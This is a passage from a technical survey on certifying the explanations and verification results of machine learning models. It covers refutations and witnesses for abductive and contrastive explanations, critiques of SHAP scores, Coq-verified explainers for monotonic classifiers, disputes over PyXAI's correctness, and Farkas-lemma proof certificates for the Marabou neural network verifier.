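Relevance is fairly easy to certify. The explainer supplies a set X that includes the postcode, a refutation showing that X is sufficient, and a witness showing that X without the postcode is not. Even if X contains unnecessary features, some abductive explanation within it must include the postcode, because no subset of X that omits the postcode is sufficient.

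Certifying irrelevance requires ruling out every such set. The claim is that, for every set X, either X is not sufficient or X without the postcode is still sufficient. This mixes "for every" and "there is" in a way that a single SAT refutation cannot cover. In complexity theory, questions of the form "is there a set such that, for every input, ...?" belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, and their negations belong to Π₂ᵖ. Both classes contain NP and coNP, and most theorists expect them to be strictly larger. Marques-Silva likewise treats deciding relevance as beyond NP. For random forests, he reports that a method built on repeated calls to a SAT solver was orders of magnitude more efficient than giving the whole question to a solver designed for such mixed formulas.

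Irrelevance is easier to certify in some cases. If the model ignores postcodes altogether, one refutation is enough. The constraints describe two applicants who differ only in postcode and get different decisions, so UNSAT means that the postcode is irrelevant for everyone. This test fails if the postcode is irrelevant for one applicant but matters for others, even though the claim about that one applicant is true. For a decision tree, a program can list all the contrastive explanations for a decision in polynomial time and check whether any of them includes the postcode.

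The duality also lets a checker confirm that a list of explanations is complete. The explainer supplies all the abductive and contrastive explanations, each with its own certificate, and the checker confirms that the contrastive list consists of exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive list. No abductive explanation can then be missing, because it would have to hit every listed contrastive explanation, and any set that does so contains a listed abductive explanation. The missing one would therefore include unnecessary features, which an abductive explanation cannot. Any feature absent from both lists is irrelevant. The lists can be huge, however. If a lender asks twenty questions and requires ten favourable answers, an applicant with twenty favourable answers has 184,756 abductive explanations.

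Since exact explanations can be long, some researchers relax the definition and accept a set of features if fixing them gives the same decision for most inputs instead of all. Marques-Silva notes that monotonicity then fails, so deleting features one at a time no longer shows whether a set is minimal. Take a model with two questions and three possible answers to each, which says "yes" if both answers are 1 or if neither is. For an applicant who answered 1 twice, fixing both answers guarantees a "yes". Fixing only one gives "yes" in a third of cases, and fixing neither gives it in five cases out of nine. If the required share is one half, removing either answer alone brings the share below it, so the pair appears to have no unnecessary features, but the empty set meets the requirement. A certificate that such an explanation is minimal would have to cover all the smaller subsets.

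### Proofs made of examples

The lender could also justify a prediction by pointing to other people's cases. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum and colleagues start with a class of possible classifiers, such as all linear ones, and a number b of mistakes to tolerate. Their certificate for giving x the label y is a subset of the training data such that every classifier in the class with at most b mistakes on the subset gives x that label. The label is correct if the true rule belongs to the class and at most b of the training examples are mislabeled. This guarantee goes further than an abductive explanation, which establishes what the model does but not whether the model is right.

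Suppose the lender records each customer's monthly income and savings in thousands of euros and wants to predict who will repay. A linear rule multiplies the two numbers by fixed weights, adds a constant to get a score, and predicts repayment if the score is at least zero. Three past customers, at (2,1), (6,1) and (4,7), all repaid. A new applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 3, which is the average of the three. Under a linear rule, the score of an average customer is the average of the customers' scores. Any linear rule that is right about the three past customers gives each of them a score of at least zero, so it also gives the new applicant at least zero and predicts that she will repay.

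The certificate consists of the three customers and a weight of one third for each. It can be checked without the lender's model by confirming that these customers are in the data and repaid, that the weights are not negative and add up to one, and that the weighted average is (4,3).

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. Here it is the triangle with the three customers at its corners. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that a point in the hull of any number of points in d dimensions is also in the hull of at most d + 1 of them. With fifty features, 51 past customers are enough, even if the lender has millions on file. Other classes of rules don't allow such short proofs. If exactly one account out of a thousand is fraudulent and nothing else connects them, a proof that a particular account is the fraudulent one must include all 999 others.

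In lending, the assumption that the true rule belongs to the class is doubtful. Two customers with the same income and savings may behave differently, and then no rule based on those two numbers is right about both. The recipient may also be unable to tell that the assumption fails. Suppose a fourth customer, at (4,2), defaulted. That point is inside the triangle, so no linear rule fits all four customers, and the assumptions are false if b is zero. The certificate with the three who repaid still passes, because the checker examines only those three. To detect the failure, somebody has to examine the whole data set, which consists of other people's financial records.

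Tolerating mistakes makes certificates longer. If one label may be wrong, the lender can supply two separate triangles around the applicant. Any linear rule that predicts default for her must misclassify at least one corner of each triangle, so it makes at least two mistakes when only one is allowed. To tolerate up to b wrong labels, this construction uses b + 1 separate groups. Blum and colleagues show that a large enough sample contains these groups, provided that correctly labelled data could settle the case at all. For an arbitrary fixed data set, the best limit they prove on certificate length for linear rules is far higher. The certificate provides no evidence that at most b labels are wrong.

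Many applicants will have no certificate of this kind, and borderline ones are the least likely to have one. Blum and colleagues measure how close a case is to the border by a number ε. To find it, take every rule in the class that mislabels the case, and ask on what share of the population the best of these rules disagrees with the truth. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to

(b + d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

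where d now measures the flexibility of the class and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a borderline applicant ε is tiny, so the lender needs a great many examples. Having many features can have the same effect. If the examples are spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions and all have the same label, then even for a point halfway from the centre to the surface, ε shrinks exponentially as d grows.

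A sample of the model's own outputs can also serve as a certificate, without any assumption about a true rule. Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, give an example with three yes-or-no features and a sample of six of the eight possible inputs. The model returns 0 for (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,0,0), and 1 for (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). Within the sample, x1 = 0 is enough for the output 0, but the model might return 1 for the missing input (0,1,0), which would make that explanation false. The explanation "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0" is safe, because both inputs that fit it are in the sample with output 0.

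Mencía and colleagues prove that an explanation is guaranteed to survive any extension of the sample if and only if the sample already contains every input that fits it. Such explanations are long, because leaving just 20 yes-or-no features open requires more than a million recorded outputs. Contrastive explanations don't have this problem, since a single recorded input with a different output remains a witness however the sample is extended.

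### Scores for features

Most people who explain models in practice use scores. The SHAP tool bases its scores on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP's version the features are the players. Let φ(S) be the average output over all inputs that share v's values on a set S of features. If the model has m features in all, the score of feature i is

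Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × ( φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) )

with the sum running over all sets S that don't contain i. The same number results from fixing the features to v's values one at a time, noting how far the average output moves when i's turn comes, and averaging over all possible orders.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva give a two-feature counterexample like the three-feature model described earlier. The input to explain is (1,1).

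| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. It is 1 with x1 fixed at 1, and 5/4 with x2 fixed at 1. Fixing x1 first changes the average from 3/4 to 1, or by +1/4. Fixing x1 second changes it from 5/4 to 1, or by −1/4. The score of x1 is the mean of these two changes, which is 0. Fixing x2 first raises the average by 1/2 and fixing it second changes nothing, so the score of x2 is 1/4. Yet x1 = 1 guarantees the output by itself. The only abductive explanation is {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant.

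The arithmetic is undisputed, and a table of outputs certifies it. Larger models are harder to certify because φ is an average over inputs, whose number doubles with every yes-or-no feature, and a single refutation or witness establishes little about an average. The SHAP tool estimates these averages, so a certificate for its output would have to bound the error. It would also have to state how common each input is, because the scores depend on this. The counterexample treats all four inputs as equally common. If x2 = 1 in only a quarter of inputs, the scores become 1/8 for x1 and 3/8 for x2. The score for x1 is no longer zero, but x2, the irrelevant feature, still ranks higher.

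The dispute is over whether the scores rank features by importance. The critics, mostly Marques-Silva and his co-authors, hold that a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges earlier reports of pitfalls in SHAP but argues that the theory itself is at fault. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the fault arises because the formula counts sets of features that should be left out. In the counterexample, x2's whole score comes from the order in which x1 is still free, so the average includes inputs with x1 = 0.

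Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two approaches measure different things, so a mismatch between them is not an error. They reply that an irrelevant feature appears in no minimal set of changes that alters the prediction, so changing the prediction never requires changing that feature. This supports calling the feature unimportant for this decision, though it can still shift the average that SHAP measures.

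SHAP's defenders have mostly argued that it is useful. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that concedes limitations but cites the tool's "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in scientific discoveries and the more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. They answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts such criticisms as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until its target is perfectly defined. These are reasons to keep using SHAP with care, but they don't rebut the counterexample, which disproves the common reading of a zero score as "this feature played no part".

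*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* argues that Shapley values are not in themselves the problem. It proposes keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the average φ(S) with 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In the counterexample, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0. For the lender's applicant (1,1,1), income scores 2/3 and the other two facts 1/6 each. These scores are also easier to certify. Refutations for {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, together with the witnesses (0,1,1) and (1,0,0), determine by monotonicity which of the eight sets of features are sufficient, and the scores can then be calculated by arithmetic. SHAP's own definition gives 11/24 for income and 1/12 for each of the others, so both methods produce the same ranking in this case.

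Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of their own tool on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Average overlap ranged from 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, which is more varied than their conclusion of "essentially no correlation" suggests. Their tool checked sufficiency on a sample of inputs, so its scores were not certified either.

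## Certifying the program that computes explanations

A certificate for an explanation such as "your proof of income and your guarantor were enough" covers only one applicant. Developers can instead prove once that their explainer is right about every applicant. Hurault and Marques-Silva presented such a proof, *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, at a conference in July 2023. They describe it as an initial effort and limit it to monotonic classifiers, which a short algorithm can explain without a solver.

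### An algorithm for monotonic classifiers

A classifier is monotonic if raising the value of a feature never lowers the class. This requires an order on each feature's values and on the classes. Write a ≤ b if no feature has a higher value in a than in b. Then κ is monotonic if, for all inputs a and b,

a ≤ b ⟹ κ(a) ≤ κ(b)

The lender's rule x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) is monotonic, because nobody loses the loan by gaining proof of income, a guarantor or savings. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, observe that many classification tasks require this property. One of their examples is admission to a master's course, where a higher exam mark never counts against a student. (The monotonicity in the previous section was a property of sets of features, and it holds for every model.)

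The algorithm keeps track of two applicants, a lowest and a highest, who both start out identical to the applicant v whose decision needs explaining. To free a feature, it gives the lowest applicant that feature's lowest value and the highest applicant its highest value, and then runs the model on both. If they get the same decision, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm restores v's value in both and the feature is fixed again. For v = (1,1,1), starting with savings, the steps are:

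| Feature freed | Lowest applicant | Highest applicant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 (savings) | (1,1,0), granted | (1,1,1), granted | stays free |
| x2 (guarantor) | (1,0,0), refused | (1,1,1), granted | fixed again |
| x1 (income) | (0,1,0), refused | (1,1,1), granted | fixed again |

The features still fixed at the end are x1 and x2, so the explanation is {x1, x2}.

Two applicants are enough for each test because everyone who shares v's values on the fixed features lies between the lowest and the highest such applicant. Their classes must also lie between the classes of these two, so if the two have the same class, everyone between them has it too. Once the algorithm has fixed a feature again, it never has to reconsider that feature, because freeing more features can only make the decision easier to change.

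Starting with the guarantor instead of savings gives the other abductive explanation, {x1, x3}. The highest applicant matters when the lender has refused someone, such as (1,0,0), who has only proof of income. Freeing x3 makes the highest applicant (1,0,1), whom the lender approves, so x3 has to be fixed again, and so does x2 for the same reason. Freeing x1 does not change the decision, since the lender refuses both (0,0,0) and (1,0,0). The explanation for the refusal is that she had neither a guarantor nor savings.

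A similar algorithm finds contrastive explanations. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, as long as the lowest and highest applicants still get different decisions. For (1,1,1), it can fix savings and then the guarantor, because the lender still refuses (0,1,1). It can't also fix income, so the contrastive explanation is {x1}.

Both algorithms run the model twice per feature. They treat the model as a black box and use only its outputs, so nobody has to translate it into constraints and risk making an encoding error.

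### What the proof covers

Hurault and Marques-Silva proved the algorithms correct in Coq and extracted a program from the proofs. They used this program to compute the explanations in their experiments, and they report that the approach scales.

Even an algorithm this short can be implemented incorrectly. Suppose the program frees income first, and the programmer forgot to make it restore income in the lowest applicant when the test fails. That applicant then has no proof of income for the rest of the run, so the lender refuses her in every later test and the program fixes every feature. It reports {x1, x2, x3}, which guarantees the loan but includes a feature that isn't needed. The program doesn't crash, and nothing in the output looks wrong. A proof that the program is correct for every input rules out such mistakes.

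For monotonic classifiers, a certificate for each answer would also take little computation. To confirm {x1, x2}, a checker only has to run the model and see that it grants the loan for (1,1,0) and refuses it for (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). The algorithm already runs the model on all three inputs. The refused customer from Austria could then have her explanation checked without trusting that the agency had run the verified program. But both the proof and these certificates depend on the model being monotonic.

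If that assumption is false, the verified program can give a false explanation. For example, suppose a medical model uses only blood pressure and flags patients whose reading is either very low or very high. For a patient with very high blood pressure, the algorithm frees this one feature and compares the model's outputs at the lowest and highest possible values. The model flags both, so the feature stays free and the explanation is the empty set. This means the model would flag the patient whatever her blood pressure was, which is false because it doesn't flag normal readings. The Coq proof is still valid, because it covers only models that satisfy the assumption.

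Proving that a model is monotonic requires a claim about every pair of inputs, although a single pair can disprove it, so a solver would need an encoding of the model. The constraints would describe two applicants, one of whom is at least as well placed as the other on every feature but receives a worse decision, and UNSAT would mean that no such pair exists. The encoding and the refutation would be needed again, but only once per model instead of once per explanation.

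ForML, a French research project on verifying machine-learned software, addresses this problem in *Abstract Interpretation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI4XAI)* (2024), an outline for a doctoral project. The outline calls the assumption "rather strong" and proposes to verify it by abstract interpretation, which follows ranges of values through a program instead of single inputs. It also aims to explain models that aren't monotonic, though this would require approximation. An analysis that overestimates what a model might do can keep a feature that isn't needed, but it won't drop one that is. Monotonicity is of interest beyond explanations too, and the journal article *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024) argues for analysing it formally in aircraft software.

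Hurault and Marques-Silva also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family of models, which they call stable classifiers. The argument about lowest and highest applicants doesn't require full monotonicity, only that whenever two inputs get the same class, everything between them gets that class too. This condition doesn't involve an order among the classes, so it can hold for a model that sorts applicants into several loan products, none better than another. For a yes-or-no decision, it adds only models in which higher values never help, and the blood pressure model still doesn't meet it.

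Later verified work has stayed close to this starting point. In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025) moved from computing one explanation to listing them, again for monotonic classifiers. In *Formally Correct Search for Interpretable DNFs*, Bousdira, Cooper and Hurault (2026) proved the correctness of an encoding used to search for models that are easy to explain, rather than to explain existing ones. In these models, both "yes" and "no" can be written as a list of alternatives with at most k facts each. The lender's rule has this form with k = 2. It grants the loan for income and a guarantor, or for income and savings, and refuses it for no income, or for no guarantor and no savings, so every decision has an explanation with at most two features. Bousdira and colleagues report that one family of such models matched the accuracy of random forests.

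ForML's stated aim is broader. According to its *Formally Certified Reasoning in Machine Learning*, ForML's programs will either have a proof of correctness or generate a certificate with each answer. Its meetings have covered topics including formal explanations of random forests.

### Explaining many trees at once

Random forests and boosted trees, the models that PyXAI explains, combine many decision trees and need not be monotonic. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six small boosted trees that sort iris flowers into three species. Each species has two trees, whose outputs are added together, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. For a flower with petals 1.4 cm long, the totals are 0.723 for setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica, so the model predicts setosa.

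The petal length alone guarantees this. When it is 1.4, the totals for setosa and virginica are fixed, because the trees that produce them test no other feature for petals that short. The two versicolor trees can contribute at most 0.361 and 0.280, which add up to 0.641, less than 0.723. A reader can check this with one addition and one comparison.

The lowest petal-length threshold in any of the trees is 2.45, however, so they treat all shorter lengths alike, and "petal length below 2.45" also guarantees setosa. Izza and colleagues fix features at their actual values and get "petal length = 1.4", while PyXAI uses the trees' own conditions and gives the range. Both approaches pick out the same feature here, but they don't always.

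This difference is central to the dispute over PyXAI. Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported in November 2025 that PyXAI had returned incorrect explanations on most of the data sets they tested. They distinguished abductive explanations that failed to guarantee the prediction from those that guaranteed it but contained unnecessary features, and also checked contrastive explanations for unnecessary features. PyXAI's developers blame the difference in definitions especially for the complaints about unnecessary features.

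### One prediction under two definitions

The developers' example, described earlier, is a 25-year-old for whom B is false and a model that returns "positive" exactly when

((A > 5) ∧ ¬(A > 30)) ∨ ((A > 5) ∧ ¬B)

where A is the age. In their medical version of the story, "positive" means that the patient may have a certain medication, and B means that she has had a particular vaccine. The two definitions give these minimal explanations:

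| | Features at their actual values | Conditions from the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | A = 25 | A is above 5 and at most 30; or A is above 5 and B is false |
| Contrastive | change A | make A at most 5; or make A above 30 and B true |

Each column is correct by its own definition. Within each column, the contrastive explanations are also the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, so we can't use the duality from the previous section to choose between the definitions.

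PyXAI's developers argue for their definition because it gives more general explanations. "A = 25" covers only 25-year-olds, while "above 5 and at most 30" covers a 25-year range. They imagine a doctor who knows that children must not have the medication. She would see nothing wrong with "the patient is 25", but from "above 5" she would learn that the model would also approve a six-year-old. Their definition also replaces the unhelpful "change A" with a change that could happen, in which the patient passes 30 and gets vaccinated.

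The critics also value generality, as the developers point out. Three of the critics co-wrote *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025), which shows how to compute the most general explanation of a tree ensemble. Widening "A = 25" as far as possible gives "above 5 and at most 30", which is PyXAI's first explanation.

The second explanation, "above 5 and B is false", is harder to defend to the patient. She is 25, and at that age the model approves her whether or not she has had the vaccine. If she asks whether her vaccination record affected the result, the answer under the features-based definition is clearly no, because B appears in none of her explanations. Under the conditions-based definition, B appears in an explanation from which nothing can be dropped. A bank customer who asks whether her postcode played a part could also get opposite answers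 under the two definitions. This gives the critics a reason to prefer their definition, at least for this question, but it doesn't make PyXAI's answer a bug.

PyXAI's developers write that the right definitions change the picture "a lot", but they give no new count, so it is unknown how many of the complaints disappear under their definition. A recount would have to test whether each listed condition, rather than each feature, is needed.

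### Errors under either definition

When a test with exact values finds someone who gets a different prediction, PyXAI's explanation is also wrong by PyXAI's own definition. That person shares the patient's exact age and vaccination record, and so also meets the conditions "above 5" and "B is false". The conditions therefore don't guarantee the prediction.

The bug that the developers conceded was of this kind. According to *Random Forest Explanations* in PyXAI's documentation, a forest with two classes predicts class 1 only if more than half the trees vote for it, so a tie means class 0. Suppose the lender's model is a forest of two trees. One votes to grant the loan if the applicant has proof of income, and the other if the applicant has a guarantor or savings. A grant needs both votes, which gives the familiar rule x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3). An explainer that counted ties as grants would explain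 the rule x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 instead and report that proof of income alone was enough.

As with the misplaced connectives, a proof log wouldn't catch this error, but running the model on (1,0,0) would. The developers say that such cases don't look frequent and would probably be rarer with more trees. That is plausible, because exact ties become less likely as votes are added and an odd number of trees rules them out, but even a rare error gives some people a wrong explanation.

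The critics also gave examples of false contrastive explanations, one for a random forest and one for boosted trees. PyXAI's developers answer that the library doesn't produce these if it uses the domain theory, which is the rules about how the conditions in the trees are connected. They say that with the theory, the library returns a different feature in the random forest example, and that this explanation is correct.

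A forest of three trees shows what goes wrong without such rules. The first tree votes to grant a loan if yearly income is above €20,000. The second votes to grant it if income is €30,000 or less, an oddity that training can produce. The third votes to grant it if there is a guarantor. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has a guarantor gets two votes out of three. At least one of the first two trees would vote for her at any income, so only losing the guarantor could change the decision.

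A solver treats "above 20,000" and "above 30,000" as separate true-or-false variables. Unless a rule links them, the solver can set the first to false and the second to true, which describes somebody who earns less than €20,000 and more than €30,000. The first two trees vote against this impossible person. The solver therefore wrongly reports that a change of income could make the applicant lose her loan.

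Leaving out the theory does less harm to abductive explanations. The solver then checks impossible applicants as well as possible ones, so an explanation that guarantees the decision for all of them also guarantees it for real people. However, the explanation may include unnecessary conditions. In the forest of three trees, the solver would return both a guarantor and an income above €20,000, when the guarantor was enough.

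It is fair to judge the library with the theory switched on, since its developers treat the theory as a crucial part of their approach. But the rule that 30,000 is more than 20,000 is arithmetic and doesn't depend on how anyone defines an explanation. A contrastive explanation that relies on an impossible person is wrong on either side's view, and the objection still applies when someone runs the library without the theory. Requiring a witness would expose the mistake immediately, because the explainer would have to supply a specific income and no number fits.

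Other errors have come from the way PyXAI reads models. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, version 1.1.1 dealt with the reported bugs, and version 2.0.0 fixed incorrect predictions and explanations with XGBoost releases newer than 1.7.3. Those releases had changed how XGBoost stores the base score, a starting amount that the model adds to the trees' total. For example, if a model predicts "yes" only when the final sum is above zero, a tree total of 0.2 and a base score of −0.5 give −0.3, so the model predicts "no". An explainer that misses the base score would explain a "yes".

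The algorithm for monotonic classifiers avoids all of these errors because it runs the model instead of encoding it for a solver. The model breaks ties and adds the base score itself, and every applicant the algorithm tries is a real combination of values. A verified explainer for forests that worked from an encoding would lack this protection. Its proof would have to cover the voting rule and the links between conditions, and it still would not rule out a program that misreads the model file.

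### Naming the definition

Suppose PyXAI supplied a certificate with the explanation "above 5 and B is false". The certificate would contain a refutation, which shows that nobody who meets both conditions gets a negative result, and two witnesses, which show that neither condition can be dropped. The witness for "above 5" is a three-year-old for whom B is false, and the witness for "B is false" is a 40-year-old for whom B is true. Both get a negative result. A checker that uses PyXAI's definition would accept this certificate.

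A checker that uses the critics' definition instead requires a 25-year-old with a negative result to show that B can't be dropped. But the model approves every 25-year-old, so the checker rejects the certificate, even though the refutation is valid and the model gives a negative result for both witnesses. A certificate therefore has to name the definition it is meant to satisfy. Otherwise, the recipient can't tell from a rejection whether the explainer made a mistake.

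Verified programs have the same limitation. Hurault and Marques-Silva's program looks for a minimal set of features. If the master's course admits anyone with a mark of at least 60 and a student has 75, the program can report that her mark was enough, but not that 60 would have been. A verified version of PyXAI could report the threshold. Each program would meet its own specification, but neither proof could show which answer the student should get.

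The definition also has to state which inputs count as possible. A domain theory can contain beliefs about the world as well as arithmetic. Suppose the lender's theory includes the rule that everyone with savings has proof of income. Then "your savings were enough" is a correct abductive explanation for the applicant (1,1,1), because the theory excludes every applicant with savings whom the lender would refuse. Without the rule the explanation is false, because the lender refuses (0,1,1), who has savings but no proof of income. A checker can confirm that the explanation follows from the theory, but not that the rule is true. Anyone relying on the explanation therefore needs to see the rule and have some reason to believe it.

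## Proof certificates for neural network verification

Neural networks are rarely monotonic and have no tree paths to read off, so checking a claim about all their inputs usually requires a solver that can do arithmetic. Solvers built for this job are called verifiers. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, warns that verifiers are prone to rounding errors as well as bugs, and that proving a mature one correct would be nearly infeasible. As with SAT solvers, the alternative is a proof certificate for each answer. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proof certificates to the existing verifier Marabou and knew of no other verifier that had them.

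### The query

A verifier answers one kind of question: does any input in this region lead to a forbidden output? UNSAT means that none does.

The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025), such a network takes five measurements, including the distance to an intruding aircraft and the relative speeds, and either recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right or reports "clear of conflict". One required property is that it never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The query is whether any measurements that describe this situation produce that output.

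A network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds them up, usually with a constant, to get a value b. It then applies an activation function to b and passes on the result f. A common activation function is ReLU, which returns b if b is positive, in which case the neuron is active, and 0 otherwise, in which case it is inactive.

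If the verifier knew which neurons were active, the whole query would consist of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming solves efficiently. Marabou starts by ignoring the ReLU rules and solving the linear part. If the linear part has no solution, neither does the query. If it has a solution that also obeys the ReLU rules, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks a neuron and splits the query into two cases:

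- active, with f = b and b ≥ 0
- inactive, with f = 0 and b ≤ 0

The verifier treats each case the same way, so the cases form a tree. At worst, each additional neuron doubles the number of branches. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits.

### Farkas' lemma

A branch ends when its linear constraints have no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that there is always a short certificate of this, consisting of one multiplier for each equation. A checker writes each equation in the form "something = 0", multiplies it by its multiplier and adds the results. Any solution must make the total 0, so if the permitted ranges of the variables keep the total from ever being higher than, for example, −2, there is no solution.

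In symbols, let the rows of a matrix A hold the equations, so that AV = 0, where V is the list of variables. Each variable Vᵢ must lie between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. A list of multipliers w turns the equations into a single sum, wᵀAV = Σ cᵢVᵢ. The list proves UNSAT if

Σ cᵢuᵢ (over all i with cᵢ > 0) + Σ cᵢlᵢ (over all i with cᵢ < 0) < 0

The left side is the largest value the sum can take, because it multiplies positive coefficients by upper bounds and negative coefficients by lower bounds. The certificate has only one number per equation, so a proof becomes long when it has many branches rather than when a single branch is hard to certify.

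### A proof with three leaves

Isac and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and two neurons. It computes b1 = x1 − x2, f1 = ReLU(b1), b2 = −2f1 and f2 = ReLU(b2), and outputs y = f2. The query is whether any x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1 give an output between 0.25 and 0.5. None do, because b2 is never positive, so the output is always 0.

The verifier starts with three equations:

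1. x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
2. −2f1 − b2 = 0
3. f2 − y = 0

It also knows that f1 is at least 0, because ReLU never returns a negative number, and that f2 is at least 0.25, because f2 equals y. (The published example sets further limits on b1, b2 and f1. They would rule out every input before any split, and the proof doesn't use them.)

The verifier splits on the first neuron. If this neuron is active, the verifier adds equation 4, b1 − f1 = 0, and splits on the second neuron. If that is active too, it adds equation 5, b2 − f2 = 0. The resulting tree has three leaves:

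| Leaf | Certificate | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive, so b1 ≤ 0 | (−1, 0, 0) | −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0, but the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| First active, second inactive, so f2 = 0 | the variable f2 | f2 is also at least 0.25 |
| Both active, so b2 ≥ 0 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) | −2x1 + 2x2 − b2 = 0, but the left side is at most −2 |

The last certificate multiplies equation 1 by −2, equation 2 by 1 and equation 4 by −2, and leaves out the other two:

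(−2x1 + 2x2 + 2b1) + (−2f1 − b2) + (−2b1 + 2f1) = −2x1 + 2x2 − b2

The terms with b1 and f1 cancel. The remaining sum is largest when x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and b2 = 0, which gives −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. Since the sum has to be 0, no input makes both neurons active and produces a forbidden output.

### What the checker does

Proofs can also contain lemmas, which are bounds that the verifier deduces to avoid splitting. In the example, equation 2 and f1 ≥ 0 imply that b2 ≤ 0. The second neuron is therefore inactive, so f2 = 0, which contradicts f2 ≥ 0.25. With this lemma, the proof needs no splits. The step from b2 ≤ 0 to f2 = 0 relies on the ReLU rule, so multipliers alone can't justify it. The proof therefore records both the multipliers that establish b2 ≤ 0 and the name of the rule that gives f2 = 0.

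The checker goes through the tree from top to bottom:

- At the root, it confirms that the stored constraints match the query.
- At a split, it confirms that the branches are the two cases of a ReLU in the query, and adds each case's equations and bounds.
- At a lemma, it checks the multipliers and confirms that the rule is on a list agreed in advance.
- At a leaf, it computes the weighted sum and confirms that its largest possible value is below zero.

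The check at splits stops a verifier from leaving out a branch. In the example, x1 − x2 is always at least 1, so the first neuron is active for every permitted input. A proof that contained only the first leaf would have a valid certificate for that leaf but would cover none of the permitted inputs.

The checker needs no search, and its arithmetic needs no division. Isac and colleagues propose simply trusting this program. Two of them later helped build another checker in the theorem prover Imandra and prove it correct.

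### Results on collision-avoidance networks

Isac and colleagues tested 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, on four properties. Marabou reported UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries. The proofs for these 113 queries had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which the checker rejected 77. It accepted every leaf for 97 queries. Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had a significant number, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems in the query.

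They then gave the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver. SMT solvers combine SAT solving with other kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and typically avoid rounding. cvc5 confirmed that each leaf was UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right and only the certificates were faulty. But for those 16 queries, the user must trust cvc5 on the repaired leaves unless it supplies proofs that can be inserted into the tree.

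Producing proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking a proof was usually considerably faster than solving the query. However, the researchers switched off those of Marabou's methods for deducing bounds that could not yet produce proofs. The 5.7% probably doesn't include the time lost by running without them.

Preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins, stayed on even though it produced no proof. The proof therefore covers only the simplified query. The checker could not detect a mistake in the simplification, any more than it could detect the misplaced connectives in the lender's encoding.

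### Shrinking proofs

Marabou's proofs can be too large to store. In a later experiment with a 16 GB limit, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. One reason is that Marabou saves all lemmas as soon as it finds them, before it is clear whether the proof will need them.

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove unnecessary lemmas. Their program works backwards from each leaf, keeping the lemmas that supplied bounds for the weighted sum, then the lemmas those depended on.

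The program also looks for slack. In the example's third leaf, the largest possible value is −2, but any value below zero would give a contradiction. The program could therefore remove a lemma if doing so loosened a bound but raised this value only to −1.

For ACAS Xu, this reduced the average proof from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to about 53,000. The simplest version, which only traces dependencies, never ran out of memory on these queries and proved 107 of them UNSAT, up from 82, though another 29 reached the five-hour time limit. Across six benchmarks, the best method cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%. It usually added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

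Individual certificates can be made smaller too. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves a limit, based on the number of variables, on how many nonzero multipliers are needed. It also proposes writing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that the checker doesn't have to round even if the verifier did.

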